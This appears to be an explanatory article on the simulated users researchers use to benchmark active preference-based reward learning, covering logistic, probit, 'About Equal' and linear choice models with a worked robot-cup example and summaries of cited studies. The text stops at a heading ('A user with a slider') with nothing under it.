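# Simulated human response models for benchmarking active preference-based reward learning

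## Active reward learning and why it is tested on simulated people

Active preference-based reward learning is a family of methods for learning how a person wants a robot or other automated system to behave. The person compares recorded examples of behaviour, usually two at a time. A program infers a scoring function from the answers and chooses the comparisons so that only a few are needed. Researchers turned to comparisons because they are easier for people than other ways of conveying a goal. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues noted in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017) that people often cannot demonstrate the motion they want from a robot arm with many joints, and that they find it hard to assign a numerical reward to an action.

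The drawback is that a choice between two options yields at most one bit of information. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) contrasts this with a demonstration, which records the person's action at every time step. Since human answers are also expensive, much of the research is about which question to ask next. Researchers usually test new methods for choosing questions on simulated people first. These are programs with a known reward function and a rule that turns it into answers.

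### Trajectories, features and rewards

A trajectory is a recorded course of behaviour, such as the path of a robot arm across a table, and a segment is a short piece of one. Features are numbers that describe a trajectory. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) set tasks for a simulated arm carrying coffee. In one of them, the features that mattered were the distance to a laptop, the distance to a person, the height above the table and how upright the cup stayed.

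Researchers usually assume that the user's reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the features, so learning the reward means learning the weights. In a simulated test, the researcher sets the user's weights, written w*, and hides them from the learning program.

Suppose a robot can carry a cup across a room along three trajectories, and a user compares them. Each trajectory has two features, its speed and how close it comes to the nearest obstacle, where a larger number means closer. The user's hidden weights on these features are w* = (0.6, −0.8), so the user dislikes near misses somewhat more than they like speed.

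| Option | Speed | Closeness to obstacle | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 × 2.0 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 × 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 1.0 = −0.5 |

A query is one question to the user, in this case "which of these two trajectories do you prefer?" The reward gap, d, is the hidden reward of one option minus that of the other. The gap is 0.6 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 1.3 for A over C.

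With a linear reward, the gap depends only on the difference between the two sets of features. A and B differ by (1.0, 0), so the second weight drops out, and no answer to that query can reveal how the user feels about obstacles. B and C differ in both features, so an answer to that query gives information about both weights. Doubling all the weights would double every gap without changing any ranking, so researchers usually limit the length of the weight vector to one. The vector (0.6, −0.8) has length one.

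Linear rewards are used for convenience, and some recent work drops them. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, score each moment of a segment with a neural network and add up the scores. The rest of the learning loop stays much the same.

### The learning loop

1. The program starts with a belief, a probability distribution over possible weights. This may be uniform, or it may come from earlier demonstrations.
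2. It scores the available queries with an acquisition function and selects the one with the highest score.
3. The user answers.
4. The program updates the belief by Bayes' rule: the new probability of a weight vector w is proportional to its old probability multiplied by P(answer | query, w), the chance that a user with weights w would have given that answer.
5. The program returns to step 2 with the new belief, and stops when it has used up its budget of questions.

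Suppose the belief starts with four equally likely candidates, and the program makes the crude assumption that people pick the higher-reward option nine times in ten, however large or small the gap in reward. It asks about A and B, and the user picks A. The program multiplies the probability of each candidate under which A is better by 0.9 and the others by 0.1, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Next, it asks about B and C, and the user picks B.

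| Candidate weights | At the start | After choosing A over B | After choosing B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.8), the truth | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Two answers raise the probability of the true candidate from 0.25 to about 0.8. Asking about A and C as the second question would have wasted the user's time. Both leading candidates rank A above C, so the expected answer would have left them tied at about 0.49 each.

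Real belief distributions are continuous and can have awkward shapes, so programs usually represent them with a large sample of weight vectors. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, drew 1,000 vectors at a time and selected queries from a pre-generated pool of 500,000 pairs. Their program asked questions in batches of ten, which saves computation but means that nine of the ten are chosen without knowing the answer to the previous question.

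### Choosing the next question

Finding the best whole sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so nearly all methods look one step ahead. They differ in what they score.

- Volume removal, which Sadigh and colleagues applied to trajectories, favours the query whose answer should eliminate the most of the current belief on average.
- Information gain favours the query whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty about the weights, measured in bits.
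- Disagreement, from Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*, finds two weight vectors that are both plausible but far apart, and shows the best trajectory under each.
- Regret, from Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, looks for two plausible weight vectors such that the best trajectory under one would be a costly mistake under the other.
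- Thompson sampling draws reward functions at random from the belief and shows the trajectories that are best under the draws.

Regret and Thompson sampling suit a slightly different goal, finding the best behaviour quickly even if some of the weights stay uncertain. With neural networks, "disagreement" usually refers instead to training several reward models and picking the query on which their predictions vary most.

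Information gain depends directly on what the program assumes about people. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write it as the difference between two uncertainties. The first is the program's uncertainty about the user's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the user's weights, which measures how close the user's choice is to a coin toss. For a good query, the first is high and the second is low. In the example, after the user has chosen A over B, the query B against C scores 1.00 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, while A against C scores 0.68 − 0.47 = 0.21 bits.

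Volume removal has no such second term. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the user the same trajectory twice achieves the best possible volume-removal score, although the answer would provide no information. Under information gain, the same question scores zero. In practice, the search for a high volume-removal score tends to find a less extreme question, but it can still produce nearly identical options, as in their example of a robot reaching for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

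### One formula, two jobs

The nine-in-ten assumption is a response model, a rule that gives the probability of each answer given the query and a reward function. Researchers generally prefer rules that make the probability depend on the size of the reward gap, such as a logistic curve, a straight line or an exponential capped at one.

A simulated test uses response models for two purposes. The model that generates the answers in step 3 is the simulator, and the model used to interpret them in step 4 is the learner's likelihood. Under information gain, the learner's likelihood also helps to choose the query. When a real person answers, there is no simulator, and the learner's likelihood is a guess about how that person responds. The diagram of the loop in *APReL*, a software library for these methods (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), has separate boxes for the human who answers and the human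 model that the software assumes.

The rule that generates simulated answers and the learner's likelihood can be different formulas. Zhou and Biyik used the same logistic rule for both, with an approximation to make the learner's update fast. In Biyik, Anari and Sadigh's tests, simulated users always picked the trajectory with the higher hidden reward, which kept random errors out of the comparison between methods, but the learner's likelihood still assumed noisy answers. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for training agents from preferences, ran a learner with a logistic likelihood against six different simulated teachers and gave it no information about which kind of error to expect.

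This choice affects what a test measures. If the formulas match, the learner interprets every answer with the right probabilities, and the results reflect how well it picks questions and computes its belief. If they differ, the results also reflect how well it performs with a wrong model of the user. A mismatch can merely slow learning. In the four-candidate example, if the simulated user never errs but the learner still assumes one slip in ten, it ends up giving the true weights a probability of 0.81 when it could have been certain. The opposite mistake is worse, because a learner that assumes perfect answers would permanently rule out the true weights after a single slip. Learning curves from two papers are therefore hard to compare without checking what each simulator and each learner assumed.

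The simulated user and the learner can also share assumptions that are less visible than a logistic curve. Merker and colleagues precede some queries with a sentence that directs the user to particular features. Their simulated user then answers based only on those features, and the learner's likelihood also ignores the others. The simulation assumes that real people can disregard everything else when a robot asks them to.

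### Why researchers simulate the person

The first reason is that scoring a learned reward requires a true one to compare it with. Researchers can't observe a person's reward function directly, as Lee and colleagues point out. With a simulated user, the researcher chooses w* beforehand and can check the learner against it after every answer.

User studies can imitate the known reward of a simulated person only by telling participants what to want. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran such a study with 25 participants to test *CRED*, a method that redesigns the robot's surroundings to make queries more revealing. They gave participants instructions such as avoiding electronics when carrying coffee over a table, then set the reward weights to match. They suspected that a few outlying results came from participants who had not followed the instructions. The "true" reward in such a study comes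 from the instructions, so participants' own preferences are a source of error.

Simulated people also let researchers repeat an experiment many times with the same users. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh drew 100 hidden weight vectors for each of five environments and tested six methods of choosing batches on each vector. Each run had 60 questions in four environments and 90 in the fifth, for 198,000 answers in all. Because every method faced the same 100 simulated users in each environment, differences between methods could not come from one method drawing easier users. A real person cannot go through the same learning process six times as if each were the first. The same paper's user study tested one method of choosing batches on ten people, who each answered 150 questions in each of two environments, for 3,000 answers in all.

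People also get tired, and some algorithms are slow. In the same experiments, a method that constructed each question from scratch needed between 36 and 146 seconds per question, depending on the environment. Delays that long could try a person's patience, which is not a problem in simulation. Tung and colleagues compared eight versions of their method and its rivals in simulation, but tested only three with participants, to avoid tiring them, and asked each person six questions per task. Merker and colleagues tested ten methods in simulation across 20 configurations with five random seeds, while their user study had 12 people and four conditions.

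Simulation also gives control over the user's mistakes. Lee and colleagues switch on one kind of error at a time to see the effect of each separately. Merker and colleagues can create a user whose demonstrations neglect one chosen feature, such as the distance to the laptop, by setting a number to zero. Finding a volunteer who reliably neglects only that feature would be harder.

Simulating users is different from simulating the robot, which researchers often do even when the users are real. For example, Merker and colleagues showed participants rendered trajectories because running arbitrary ones on a physical arm would have been unsafe.

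A method that does well on the simulator's formula may do badly with people, because simulated users cannot fully reproduce human hesitation, attention and judgement. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a study of AI assistants, acknowledges this limitation in its own simulations.

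## Logistic users: how the chance of choosing an option follows the reward gap

The standard formula for a simulated user's answers is the logistic rule. If d is the reward gap of option A over option B, the user picks A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)),

where exp(x) means the number e raised to the power x. The rationality coefficient, β (beta), sets how reliably the user picks the better option. At β = 0 every answer is a coin toss. As β grows without limit, the user becomes an oracle, who always picks the option with the higher hidden reward. Some papers call β a temperature, which can confuse readers who know the term from physics, because here a higher value means less randomness.

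For the three trajectories of the cup-carrying robot, the rule gives these chances of picking the better option:

| Query | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.6 | 0.646 | 0.953 |
| B or C | 0.7 | 0.668 | 0.971 |
| A or C | 1.3 | 0.786 | 0.998 |

The user gets more than a third of the A-or-B questions wrong at β = 1, and about one in 21 wrong at β = 5 with the same weights.

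The curve is S-shaped. It is steepest at a reward gap of zero, where its slope is β/4, and flattens towards probabilities of zero and one at the ends.

### Where the rule comes from

Ernst Zermelo devised the logistic rule in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. In Bradley and Terry's version, each item has a positive strength π, and A beats B with probability π_A / (π_A + π_B). Setting each strength to exp(β × reward) and dividing top and bottom by exp(βR_A), where R_A is the reward of A, gives the logistic rule.

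One argument for this form, which Hamilton and colleagues trace to I. J. Good in 1955, uses the odds of A over B, which are the probability of picking A divided by the probability of picking B. Good required that the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C equal the odds of A over C. At β = 1 the first two odds are 1.822 and 2.014, and their product, 3.67, is the odds of A over C. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and Good showed that the log-odds must then be the difference between one number for A and one for B, which gives the logistic rule.

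This argument does not connect those numbers to a reward function, so reward learning also assumes that each option's number is β times its hidden reward. A user could satisfy Good's condition and still violate this assumption, for example by being less sensitive to differences between two excellent trajectories.

Duncan Luce extended the idea to larger sets of options in 1959. His Choice Axiom concerns what happens to the probabilities when some options go away: the chances of the remaining options keep their proportions and simply rescale to add up to one. The only probabilities that satisfy it have the softmax form,

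P(choose k) = exp(βR_k) / [exp(βR_1) + … + exp(βR_K)],

for K options with rewards R_1 to R_K. At β = 1, a user who sees all three trajectories at once picks A with probability 0.549, B with 0.301 and C with 0.150. If the robot withdraws C, the chance of A becomes 0.549 / (0.549 + 0.301) = 0.646, the same as in the table. Robotics papers often call the softmax rule "Boltzmann rational", after a formula of the same shape in physics.

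### Noise that produces the rule

The logistic rule also describes a user who always picks the option that looks best but sees each reward with some random error. Louis Thurstone proposed this model of judgement in 1927. It gives exactly the logistic rule when the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, also called the double exponential or type I extreme value distribution. This distribution resembles a bell curve with a longer right tail, and it is the limiting distribution of the largest of many random draws.

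The proof starts by adding an independent Gumbel draw to each of V_A = βR_A and V_B = βR_B. The chance that a Gumbel draw falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

1. The probability density of A's noisy score at a value s is exp(V_A − s) × exp(−exp(V_A − s)).
2. The chance that B's noisy score falls below s is exp(−exp(V_B − s)).
3. The chance that A wins is the product of these two, integrated over all s. Substituting t = exp(−s) turns this into the integral, from zero to infinity, of exp(V_A) × exp(−t[exp(V_A) + exp(V_B)]).
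4. That integral equals exp(V_A) / [exp(V_A) + exp(V_B)], which is the logistic rule.

With more options, step 2 gains a factor for each extra rival and the denominator gains a term, which gives the softmax.

β sets the size of the error on each option, which has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β in units of reward. At β = 1, the standard deviation is about as large as the gap between A and C. At β = 5, it is 0.26, less than half the gap between A and B.

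Gumbel errors are sufficient for the rule, but whether they are necessary depends on the number of options. *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009), a book on the economics of choice, credits Daniel McFadden with proving in 1974 that logit probabilities, the economists' name for the softmax, imply extreme-value (Gumbel) errors. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) showed that this fails if the user only compares pairs, because some other error distributions give the same pairwise probabilities. Once the user also chooses among triples, only the Gumbel distribution produces the rule. The designer of a simulator that asks only pairwise questions can therefore use the rule without assuming Gumbel errors.

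### What the rule assumes about people

A logistic user's choice probabilities depend only on the gap between the two rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so two excellent trajectories are as hard to tell apart as two terrible ones with the same gap. The source of the gap doesn't matter either. Suppose a fourth trajectory, D, has speed 3.0 and closeness 2.0. Its hidden reward is 0.6 × 3.0 − 0.8 × 2.0 = 0.2, the same as B's. Choosing between A and B is simple for anyone who likes speed, since they are equally close to the obstacle and A is faster. Choosing between A and D means weighing extra speed against passing closer to the obstacle. The logistic user picks A with probability 0.646 in both cases, although a real person would probably find the first choice much easier.

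**Errors become less likely as the gap grows.** The odds of a wrong answer are exp(−βd), so each extra unit of gap divides them by the same factor. The nine-in-ten user in the earlier example has a constant error rate instead. Under the candidate weights (0.6, 0.8), C is better than B by only 0.1, so a logistic learner treats a choice of B over C as weak evidence against that candidate, whereas the nine-in-ten learner treated it as strong evidence.

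**Answers are independent.** Given the reward function, each answer depends only on the current query. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) states this assumption explicitly. It lets the learner update its belief by multiplying in the likelihood of each new answer. It also rules out effects of fatigue, practice and a wish to be consistent. Under this assumption, repeating a query makes the majority answer more reliable. If a program asks a user with β = 1 about A and B 25 times, the majority answer is right more than 90% of the time.

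That last property depends on what the noise stands for. In the economics of choice, the random term in a person's utility can stand for things the researcher cannot observe. If a person picks B because of something missing from the robot's features, such as how loud its motor is, they may well pick B all 25 times. The learner would then count one piece of evidence as 25 independent ones.

**Adding an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged.** This restates Luce's axiom and only matters for queries with three or more options. It gives odd results when some options are nearly identical. Suppose the robot shows A, B and a second trajectory almost identical to B. At β = 1 the chance of picking A falls from 0.646 to 0.477 because B in effect appears twice. A person who prefers A to B would probably keep choosing A about as often.

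Yellott started from a milder requirement, that someone choosing among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk should be just as likely to choose coffee when offered an equal number of identical copies of each drink. He proved that, among models that add independent, identically distributed errors to the options' values, only those with Gumbel errors meet this requirement for any number of copies. These errors give the softmax, under which copying only one drink still changes each drink's share of choices.

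### Beta and the size of the weights

The logistic rule multiplies each reward gap by β, and the gaps of a linear reward are proportional to its weights, so only the product of β and the weights affects the answers. A user with β = 5 and weights (0.6, −0.8) behaves exactly like one with β = 1 and weights (3, −4). The two cannot be told apart from any number of answers, so either β or the scale of the weights has to be fixed by convention.

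Economists usually fix the scale of the noise. Bierlaire, in *Choice with multiple alternatives*, sets it to one for estimation and lets the coefficients take whatever size fits. Robotics researchers often restrict the weights instead. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) combines these approaches. Its formula for answers has no β, which is equivalent to setting β = 1, and it limits weight vectors to length one or less, so a shorter vector represents a noisier user with the same tastes.

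*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) uses different values of β in its simulator and its learner. It studies cases where a robot's surroundings change how much a feature matters. For instance, distance from a stove matters only when the stove is on. The simulated robot arm carries a block, a cup or a utensil, and the user compares single snapshots of the arm instead of whole trajectories.

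Forsey-Smerek and colleagues built the simulated user in three steps:

1. They wrote functions that adjust each feature to its context and return a value between 0 and 1.
2. They defined the hidden reward as a weighted sum of three adjusted features. Each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which allows 125 combinations per environment.
3. They generated answers by the logistic rule with β = 20, a value they settled on by experiment. If two rewards are within 0.01 of each other, the user calls them equivalent.

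The same β applies to a second type of question, in which the user says which snapshot better respects one named feature. For these questions, the formula uses the adjusted feature instead of the reward.

Such a user rarely errs, picking the better snapshot with probability 0.88 when the reward gap is 0.1 and 0.98 when it is 0.2. The learner treats β as unknown and fixes it at 1. If the learner had the true weights, this setting would give probabilities of only 0.52 and 0.55 for the same gaps.

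This mismatch probably does little harm in the study. The learner fits the reward weights without limiting the length of the weight vector or penalizing large values, so the weights can grow to make up for the missing factor of 20. They do not have to grow by the full factor, because the main score is the percentage of held-out pairs that the learned reward ranks correctly, which does not depend on the vector's length.

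A Bayesian learner with weights fixed at length one does not have this freedom. If the user again picks A over B and then B over C in the earlier example with four candidates, a learner that assumes β = 5 gives the true weights a probability of 0.70. A learner that assumes β = 1 gives them only 0.41 because it treats each answer as much less reliable.

Assuming too high a β carries the same risk as assuming perfect answers, but in a milder form. A user with β = 5 will wrongly pick B over A about once in 21 tries. A learner that assumes β = 20 gives the same mistake a probability of about one in 160,000 under the true weights, and it may need many correct answers to recover.

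### How researchers set beta

β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, so researchers often choose it by the error rate it produces. Ellis and colleagues tuned β until about 95% of the simulated answers agreed with the true reward. Zhou and Biyik first put the trajectory rewards on a common scale, then used β = 7 for every task. Their simulated users answered roughly 5–15% of queries wrongly, depending on the task.

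Suppose the rewards in a pool of trajectories follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, and a program asks a logistic user to compare random pairs. The user chooses the lower-reward trajectory in about 27% of queries at β = 1, 8% at β = 5 and 2% at β = 20. If the rewards were twice as spread out, half the β would give the same error rates. Readers therefore need to know both β and the spread of rewards to tell how noisy the user is.

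An error rate is easier to interpret, but it depends on both the user and the queries. In the running example, a user with β = 4 who answers all three queries equally often is right 95.1% of the time. The same user, following the same formula, is right 91.7% of the time if the program asks only about A and B, and 99.5% of the time if it asks only about A and C.

Because each active learning method chooses its own questions, two methods might receive answers of quite different quality from the same simulated user, even if a researcher has tuned β so that the user answers 95% of random pairs correctly. In simulations by Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, users gave fewer wrong answers when the program chose queries by information gain than when it chose them by volume removal, especially early on. Information gain favours easy questions, which under the logistic rule are those with large reward gaps.

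This advantage is fair if real people also make fewer mistakes when the reward gap is large, because a method that finds easy questions would then get cleaner data from them too. But if a person's mistakes come mainly from inattention, the method benefits in simulation from avoiding close questions that would not cause that person many more mistakes. Reporting the error rate each method encountered would at least show how much of its lead could come from cleaner answers.

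### Gaussian noise

Thurstone himself assumed errors that follow the normal, or Gaussian, distribution. If each option's error has standard deviation σ, the difference between two errors has standard deviation √2 × σ, and the rule becomes

P(A over B) = Φ(d / (√2 σ)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below x. Statisticians call this the probit or Thurstone–Mosteller model. The parameter σ works in the opposite direction to β, so a larger value means a less reliable user.

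For most pairs, the probit and logistic models give nearly the same probabilities. With σ = 1.13, the probit curve is as steep at zero gap as the logistic curve with β = 1. The probit user then picks the better option in the three example queries with probabilities 0.647, 0.670 and 0.792, compared with 0.646, 0.668 and 0.786 for the logistic user. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar results when fitted to data. According to Yellott, Thurstone regarded the normal distribution as a tentative choice and suggested trying others.

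The two rules differ on easy questions. At β = 5, a logistic user picks C over A about once in 670 tries, while a probit user with the same steepness at zero does so about once in 43,000. A learner that assumes Gaussian noise will therefore assign a much lower probability to a mistake on an easy question, and when one occurs, it will move its belief further in the wrong direction.

Gaussian noise gives a simpler formula for the choice probability than the logistic rule does when the learner's belief is also Gaussian. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, used a Gaussian process to learn rewards that are not weighted sums of features. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the rewards of any set of trajectories are jointly normal. The learner's uncertainty about a reward gap is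 therefore also normal, and its variance adds to the variance of the user's noise. If the learner expects a gap of m with variance g, it predicts that the user will pick A with probability Φ(m / √(2σ² + g)).

With this formula and an approximation for the user's own uncertainty, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues could calculate information gain directly, without sampling many reward functions for each possible query. They still had to approximate the belief update after each answer. They also simulated users with the probit rule. The hidden rewards were linear or quadratic in the features, with coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution. Because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the answers, they fixed the reward of one arbitrary point at zero.

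### Letting the user answer "About Equal"

The rules so far force the user to pick a winner even when both options are identical. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues added an "About Equal" answer, building on work by K. S. Krishnan from 1977. It needs one more parameter, δ (delta), the smallest difference that the user can perceive. With β = 1, the three probabilities are

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − d)),

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + d)),

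P(About Equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B).

The three probabilities add up to one. At δ = 0, the third answer has zero probability and the formulas reduce to the ordinary logistic rule. The formulas describe a user who sees the reward gap with logistic noise and names a winner only if the gap they see is larger than δ. In *Context Matters*, by contrast, equivalence answers depend on the true gap, without noise.

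With δ = 1, the value used in the experiments, the example queries give:

| Query | Picks the better option | "About Equal" | Picks the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.401 | 0.431 | 0.168 |
| B or C | 0.426 | 0.420 | 0.154 |
| A or C | 0.574 | 0.334 | 0.091 |
| Two identical options | 0.269 (either one) | 0.462 | 0.269 (the other) |

With the extra answer available, many wrong choices become "About Equal" answers. For A and B, the chance of a wrong choice falls from 0.354 to 0.168, and when the user names a winner, they are right 70% of the time instead of 65%. But a user who sees the same trajectory twice still claims to prefer one of the copies more than half the time. A larger δ would make that rarer, but it would also produce more "About Equal" answers to questions with a real difference.

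In the simulations by Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, offering the third answer consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. It also reduced volume removal's tendency to favour identical pairs. With three possible answers, the maximum volume-removal score is 0.67, but at δ = 1 an identical pair scores only 0.64, so a more useful question can now score higher. Information gain still learned faster than volume removal, with or without the third answer.

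## Linear users: straight-line choice probabilities and slider ratings

Papers on reward learning use the word "linear" for three separate assumptions about a user:

- With a linear reward, what the user wants is a weighted sum of features.
- With a linear link, the probability that the user picks an option rises in a straight line with the reward gap.
- With a linear rating, the user reports a number, such as the position of a slider, that is proportional to the reward gap.

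A simulated user can have any combination of these. The cup-carrying robot's user has had a linear reward and a logistic link so far, but could instead have a curved reward and a linear link.

### A straight line from gap to probability

A user with a linear link picks A over B with probability

P(A over B) = 1/2 + d/c,

where d is the reward gap and c sets the amount of noise. A larger c means a less reliable user, so c works in the opposite direction to β.

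A probability cannot exceed one, so d/c must be at most 1/2. This has to hold for the largest reward gap L between any two available trajectories, so c must be at least 2L. In the example, L is the gap of 1.3 between A and C, so the smallest permitted c is 2.6.

The line has slope 1/c, and the logistic curve has slope β/4 at a gap of zero. The two rules therefore agree for small gaps when c = 4/β. A logistic user with β = 1 corresponds to a linear user with c = 4:

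| Query | Reward gap | Logistic, β = 1 | Linear, c = 4 | Linear, c = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.6 | 0.646 | 0.650 | 0.731 |
| B or C | 0.7 | 0.668 | 0.675 | 0.769 |
| A or C | 1.3 | 0.786 | 0.825 | 1.000 |

The logistic curve flattens as the gap grows and the line does not, so the two users differ most on the easiest query.

A more reliable logistic user has no linear counterpart for these queries. Matching β = 5 would need c = 0.8, which puts the probability of choosing A over B at 1.25. The designer could cap probabilities at 1, but the user would then never err when the gap is above 0.4, as it is in all three queries.

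The lower limit on c makes linear users noisy on most questions. Even at the minimum, c = 2L, a user comparing two trajectories whose rewards differ by half the largest gap picks the better one only 75% of the time. In a pool of 200 trajectories with normally distributed rewards and a standard deviation of 1, the best and worst rewards will typically be about 5.5 apart. The minimum c is then about 11, and at that value the linear user answers about 40% of random pairs wrongly, compared with 27% for the logistic user with β = 1. Adding one trajectory with a much lower reward than the rest would raise the minimum c and make the linear user less reliable on every other pair, but it wouldn't change the logistic user's answers to those pairs.

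A learner that assumes a linear link needs an even larger c, because its formula must give valid probabilities for every weight vector it considers. The features of A and C differ by (1.5, −0.5). A weight vector of length one can produce a gap as large as 1.58 from that difference, so c must be at least 3.16.

The linear rule also fails the condition on odds that I. J. Good used to derive the logistic rule. At c = 4, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C are 3.86, while the odds of A over C are 4.71. The leads over 50% add up instead, so 15 points for A over B plus 17.5 points for B over C equal the 32.5 points for A over C.

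### Why proofs use the linear link

The linear link is popular in the theory of dueling bandits. In a dueling bandit problem, a program repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one the user prefers, whereas in an ordinary bandit problem it picks one option and observes a numerical reward. The program's regret is the total reward it loses by showing options worse than the best one. To keep regret low, it has to show good options while it is still learning.

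Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, used a linear link to turn the second problem into the first. They assumed rewards between 0 and 1 and set c = 2, the smallest value that this range allows. The idea also works with the cup example at c = 4:

1. Keep B as a fixed opponent, and record a win against it as 1 and a loss as 0.
2. On average, A scores 0.65, C scores 0.325, and B scores 0.5 against a copy of itself.
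3. These averages are the hidden rewards divided by 4, plus 0.45.

An ordinary bandit algorithm can therefore treat each win or loss as a noisy numerical reward. The option with the highest reward also has the highest chance of winning, and every other option's shortfall in win probability is a quarter of its shortfall in reward, so multiplying a bound on the algorithm's regret in wins by 4 gives a bound on its regret in reward.

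Under the linear rule, B's win rate depends only on the opponent's average reward, even when the opponent varies at random. If B faces A half the time and C half the time, it wins 51.25% of the duels, the same as against a single opponent with their average reward of 0.15. The logistic rule lacks this property. At β = 5, B wins 50.9% of duels against the mixture but would win 56.2% against the average opponent.

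Ailon and colleagues relied on this for an algorithm called Doubler, which works in phases that double in length. In each phase, a bandit algorithm chooses one option and Doubler draws the other at random from the bandit algorithm's choices in the previous phase. They proved that if the bandit algorithm's regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, Doubler's regret grows at most with the square of that logarithm.

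Linearity is convenient for such proofs but not always necessary. The same paper extends the analysis of another algorithm to links that satisfy a looser condition. It also simulates six options with five sets of values and three links, including the linear and logistic ones. Sparring, an algorithm for which the researchers had no regret bound, did best in every setting.

Those simulations varied the noise as well as the shape of the link. At a reward gap of 0.6, the linear user picked the better option with probability 0.8, and the logistic user (β = 1) with probability 0.646.

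Another of their tests used choice probabilities that earlier researchers had estimated from a working search engine. The best method of ranking results beat the second best in 55% of comparisons, and the second best beat the third best in 55%. Given those figures, a linear user would prefer the best method to the third best 60% of the time, and a logistic user would do so almost exactly as often, but the estimated probability was 55%.

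Later theoretical work kept the linear link. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) lists the logistic, probit and linear links as compatible with its setting, then restricts its analysis to the linear one. *Dueling Bandits* (2022) uses the linear link to bound regret when the program can compare more than two options at once.

### Dueling Posterior Sampling

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) applies the linear link to whole trajectories. The program is not given a model of how its environment responds to actions. In each round, it uses Thompson sampling to choose two behaviours for the user to compare, sampling a model of the environment along with each reward function.

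The features of a trajectory are the number of times it takes each possible action in each possible state. Its reward is a weighted sum of these counts, so the proof combines a linear reward with a linear link. If the program records each answer as +1/2 or −1/2, the average answer is d/c. For A against B at c = 4, the average is 0.65 × 1/2 − 0.35 × 1/2 = 0.15, which is 0.6/4. Each answer is therefore a weighted sum of feature differences plus a bounded error that averages zero. This meets the conditions for ordinary linear regression, so Novoseller and colleagues could use existing results on linear bandits. They proved what was, to their knowledge, the first regret guarantee for reinforcement learning from preferences. The guarantee describes how regret grows in the long run but gives no bound for a fixed number of rounds.

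Their experiments used mostly logistic users. They ran each algorithm 100 times in each of three simulated environments:

- RiverSwim has six states and two actions. A small reward is easy to find, and a larger one requires the program to keep choosing the other action.
- The second environment is a set of randomly generated problems with ten states and five actions.
- In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley.

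In the first two environments, the logistic users had β = 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 1,000. Mountain Car has larger reward gaps, so its users had β = 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 1,000. Each environment also had one linear user.

For the linear user, the researchers set c to twice the number of steps in a trajectory times the gap between the highest and lowest reward for a single step. This keeps the probabilities valid even if one trajectory earns the highest reward at every step and the other the lowest. Real pairs rarely differ that much. With 50 steps, a trajectory whose total reward is higher by ten times the single-step gap is chosen only 60% of the time. The linear user was noisier than all four logistic users, as the researchers point out, so the tests cannot separate the effect of a straight line from that of more noise. Adding a logistic user with β = 4/c would have made that possible.

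The method did well in all three environments and beat an earlier preference-based algorithm. The researchers tried three ways of inferring rewards from the answers, and the two based on Gaussian processes often did better than the linear regression covered by the proof. They tuned the earlier algorithm separately for each user but their own method only on the nearly error-free user, which if anything favoured the earlier algorithm.

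In RiverSwim, most variants did best with the logistic user at β = 1, who makes some mistakes, rather than the nearly perfect user at β = 1,000. According to the researchers, accurate answers make it harder to escape the small, easy reward. An occasional wrong answer can keep the program exploring until it finds the larger one. More reliable simulated users do not always produce better scores, at least when the score counts reward earned during learning.

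The formula in the paper's definitions is the better one for reproducing the linear user. The experiments section omits the 1/2 and gives the probability as d/c, which would be zero for two equal trajectories and negative for the worse of two unequal ones. The omission is probably a misprint, since d/c runs from −1/2 to 1/2 with the stated c. The definitions also multiply the gap by c, while the experiments section divides by it.

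### A user with a slider

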